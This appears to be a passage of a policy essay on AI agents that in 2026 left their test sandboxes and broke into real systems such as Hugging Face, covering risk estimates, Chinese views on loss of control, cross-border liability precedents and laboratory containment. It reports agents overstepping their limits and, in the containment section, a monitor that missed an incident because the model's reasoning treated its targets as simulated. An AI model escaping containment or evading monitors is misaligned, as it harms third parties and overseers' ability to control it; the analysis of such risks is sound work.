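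Part of the disagreement comes from the number of things that have to go wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain in which a dangerous process has real effects, spreads widely, defeats attempts to stop it, causes a catastrophe and leaves no way to recover. Suppose two people agree that five such steps are necessary, but one gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and the other gives each a 20% chance. Their estimates for the whole chain are then about 3% and 0.03%, so a 2.5-fold difference on each step becomes a difference of about 100-fold in the result.

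The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence for the start of the chain, in which agents leave a test and break into real systems. Sceptics could previously dismiss this as speculation. The incidents are much weaker evidence about the later steps, since the agents either finished their runs or stopped when people shut down the test, so people who doubted those steps have little reason to change their minds.

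Even so, opinion has probably moved towards concern. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic in March that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Neither organisation knew then that an early version of the model had broken into other people's systems in January. That incident was far from a catastrophe, so the judgment may still be right, but it rested on incomplete evidence.

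In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the Hugging Face break-in a major warning shot that might be the last. This was a personal view, and there is no agreed way to test it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists methods for assessing the risk of losing control among the things researchers still need to develop.

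### The view from Beijing

Chinese policymakers have tended to see AI as more manageable. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, said in an AFP article published by Gulf News that the government regards AI as something like electricity or the car, very useful and "ultimately manageable through regulation". This is his description, not an official statement.

The comparison with electricity is less reassuring than it sounds, because even a manageable technology can fail across borders. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, and a software fault kept the operators from seeing the alarms. The failure spread through the shared grid and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Canadians had depended on an Ohio company to keep trees away from its lines. After the blackout, both countries made common reliability standards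 compulsory for companies on the grid.

There were several signs in 2026 that Beijing was becoming more concerned about loss of control. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how three American policy specialists travelled to China two weeks before the May summit to discuss the issue with their counterparts. An analysis from Fudan University, citing the Wall Street Journal, listed loss of control among three AI risks that the two governments were considering for the agenda. In July, Xi Jinping told an AI conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, wants an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development, so it has a reason to look for encouraging statements.

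The summer's incidents added to the concern. Wu Shizhong of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said at a trade fair in Hangzhou in September that risks from within AI systems now exceeded those from outside attackers, according to Yicai Global's *AI Rapidly Reshaping Cybersecurity Landscape, Digital Trade Expo Hears* (2026). Tse also thinks recent incidents and the pace of progress have made the issue a higher priority for Beijing.

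The change is real but limited. China rejected the slowdown that American companies proposed that same month, and "control" in an official speech may refer to the government's control over technology as much as to people's control over machines. Still, now that the Chinese government talks about preventing loss of control, it cannot easily dismiss the danger as an American fantasy.

### Counting only one's own people

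The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people and China about 17%, so if a disaster threatened everyone equally, about 96% of the people at risk would be outside the United States and about 83% would be outside China.

These shares affect how much risk a government will accept. Suppose an American project is certain to bring $10 trillion of benefits, all to Americans, but might also cause a disaster that does $1,000 trillion of harm, spread evenly over the world. A government that counts harm to everyone should accept the project only if the chance of disaster is below 1%, because $10 trillion is 1% of $1,000 trillion. But only $42 trillion of the harm would fall on Americans, so a government that counts only harm to them would accept a chance of up to 24%.

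Each American would gain about $29,000 from the project and lose about $122,000 in a disaster, while each Kenyan would gain nothing from the project and lose the same amount in a disaster.

In general, the risk that a self-interested government accepts is higher than the risk acceptable to the world by this factor:

excess risk = share of benefits at home ÷ share of world population

The table holds total benefits and harm constant and varies the share of the benefits that stays in the country running the project. When all the benefits stay there, the factor is about 24 for the United States and six for China. It shrinks as more of the benefits go to other countries.

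| Share of benefits that stays at home | Highest risk a self-interested US government accepts | Highest risk a self-interested Chinese government accepts | Highest risk acceptable if everyone counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24% | 5.9% | 1% |
| 50% | 12% | 2.9% | 1% |
| 17% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| 4.2% | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |

In the last row, Americans get a share of the benefits equal to their share of the world's population, so their government's interest matches the world's. If they got less, their government would be more cautious than the world as a whole should want. Cheap exports, open models and published medical research move a country down the table by sending more of the benefits abroad. This makes its government more careful but doesn't make the technology safer, and people abroad don't consent to the risks by receiving the benefits.

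The problem is much worse when the developer is a small country. Singapore has less than 0.1% of the world's people. If it ran the same project and kept all the benefits, each resident would gain about $1.6 million, so a purely self-interested government would go ahead even if disaster were certain. No real government reasons like this, and money could not compensate anyone for a disaster that killed them. But the example shows why a developer country's willingness to run a risk is weak evidence that the risk is reasonable for its neighbours.

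The calculation also has limits for large countries. Real disasters don't fall evenly: a poor country with weak hospitals might suffer more than its share, while an agent that attacks data centres would do much of its damage in the United States, which has the most of them. And if a disaster could kill everyone, a government that cared only about Americans would still have an overwhelming reason to prevent it. Disagreement about the probability may then matter more than national selfishness, since the two people who disagreed modestly about each of five steps ended up about 100 times apart, a much larger gap than the factor of 24.

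### Whether a disputed risk gives outsiders a claim

A country developing AI could answer that nobody knows these probabilities. On this view, foreigners can complain about the break-ins that happened, but they have no claim based on the risk of extinction, which many experts consider very unlikely. If they did, anyone could justify interfering in another country's laboratories by imagining a disaster.

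Governments don't accept that argument for other dangerous technologies. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty that applies mainly in Europe, requires a country to notify and consult its neighbours about projects, such as nuclear power stations, that are likely to cause them significant harm. Britain did not notify its neighbours about Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant in south-west England, because it thought serious harm abroad was unlikely. In 2016, the treaty's compliance committee found that Britain should have notified them, since nobody could rule out a major accident.

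Smallpox is a closer comparison because the danger comes from laboratories that sell nothing. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the virus. The chance of a leak from either is small, and nobody can calculate it precisely. Yet both countries accept inspections by the World Health Organization, and a committee of experts from other countries reviews their research proposals.

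Compensation also has a precedent. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space is liable for the damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada made a claim, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars without anyone first having to settle how likely the crash had been.

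The comparisons with radiation and smallpox are imperfect. Everyone knows that those can kill, so people dispute only how likely an accident is. With AI, experts also dispute whether a system could ever do harm on the largest scale, which weakens claims based on extinction alone. This dispute does not affect claims about smaller disasters, such as an agent shutting down a foreign hospital's network, because the 2026 incidents show how an agent could get in.

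Uncertainty also doesn't make the expected harm small. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the expected number of deaths is about 31 million, some 30 million of them outside the United States. Those figures cover all AI development worldwide for the rest of the century, but if one project contributed a thousandth of the risk, its share would still be about 31,000 expected deaths. The 0.38% estimate is little more than an informed guess, so this calculation cannot prove that any particular project is too dangerous, but it does show that a risk's low probability is a poor reason to ignore the people exposed to it.

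If outsiders lost their claims whenever the probability was disputed, a developer would also benefit from not investigating, because it could then truthfully say that it knew of no incidents. The company that trains a model has the best evidence about how it behaves, and outsiders can't improve on that evidence without access to the model. Anthropic learned of its four incidents only because it looked for them.

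Foreign governments could object to a project by citing imaginary disasters, so what they can demand should depend on their evidence. The Espoo Convention gives neighbours information and a hearing, but the country building the plant makes the decision. A foreign government that wants more, such as an end to the project, should have to show more than that a catastrophe is imaginable.

### What a laboratory can contain

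Developers test agents inside sandboxes, which are computers set up to isolate a program from everything else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in July the company had been relying largely on this one layer of defence. Anthropic has since added programs that watch agents as they work and block attempts to leave the sandbox. OpenAI has tightened its sandboxes and now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models during training and testing. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

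Better containment at the laboratory could probably have prevented every one of these break-ins. The effect is therefore containable for now, and foreigners have good reason to complain if a developer hasn't taken such precautions.

But prevention has to work nearly every time, because developers run so many tests. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs out of 141,006. At that rate, a million runs would include more than 40 harmful ones. The rate should fall now that Anthropic has corrected the faulty connections, but laboratories are running more agents for longer periods.

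Monitoring also has weaknesses. When Anthropic tried one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed it because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Other monitors caught the incident, which is a good reason to use several kinds. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents. OpenAI's pause in September followed another escape.

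A developer could isolate a model completely by running it on machines with no outside connection. This would suit a short test of a very dangerous model. It is much less practical the rest of the time, since agents are useful largely because they can search the web, send messages and work on other people's computers.

One laboratory also cannot contain another's models. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If someone runs an open model on a home computer and loses control of it, no company can switch it off, and there may be no security team to notice. The model's country of origin could have prevented that only by stopping the release.

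Even a well-run laboratory has to respond quickly. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Hugging Face's record of the July attack contains more than 17,000 events. If the agents' activity was spread evenly over a two-day weekend, there were about 180 events every half hour.
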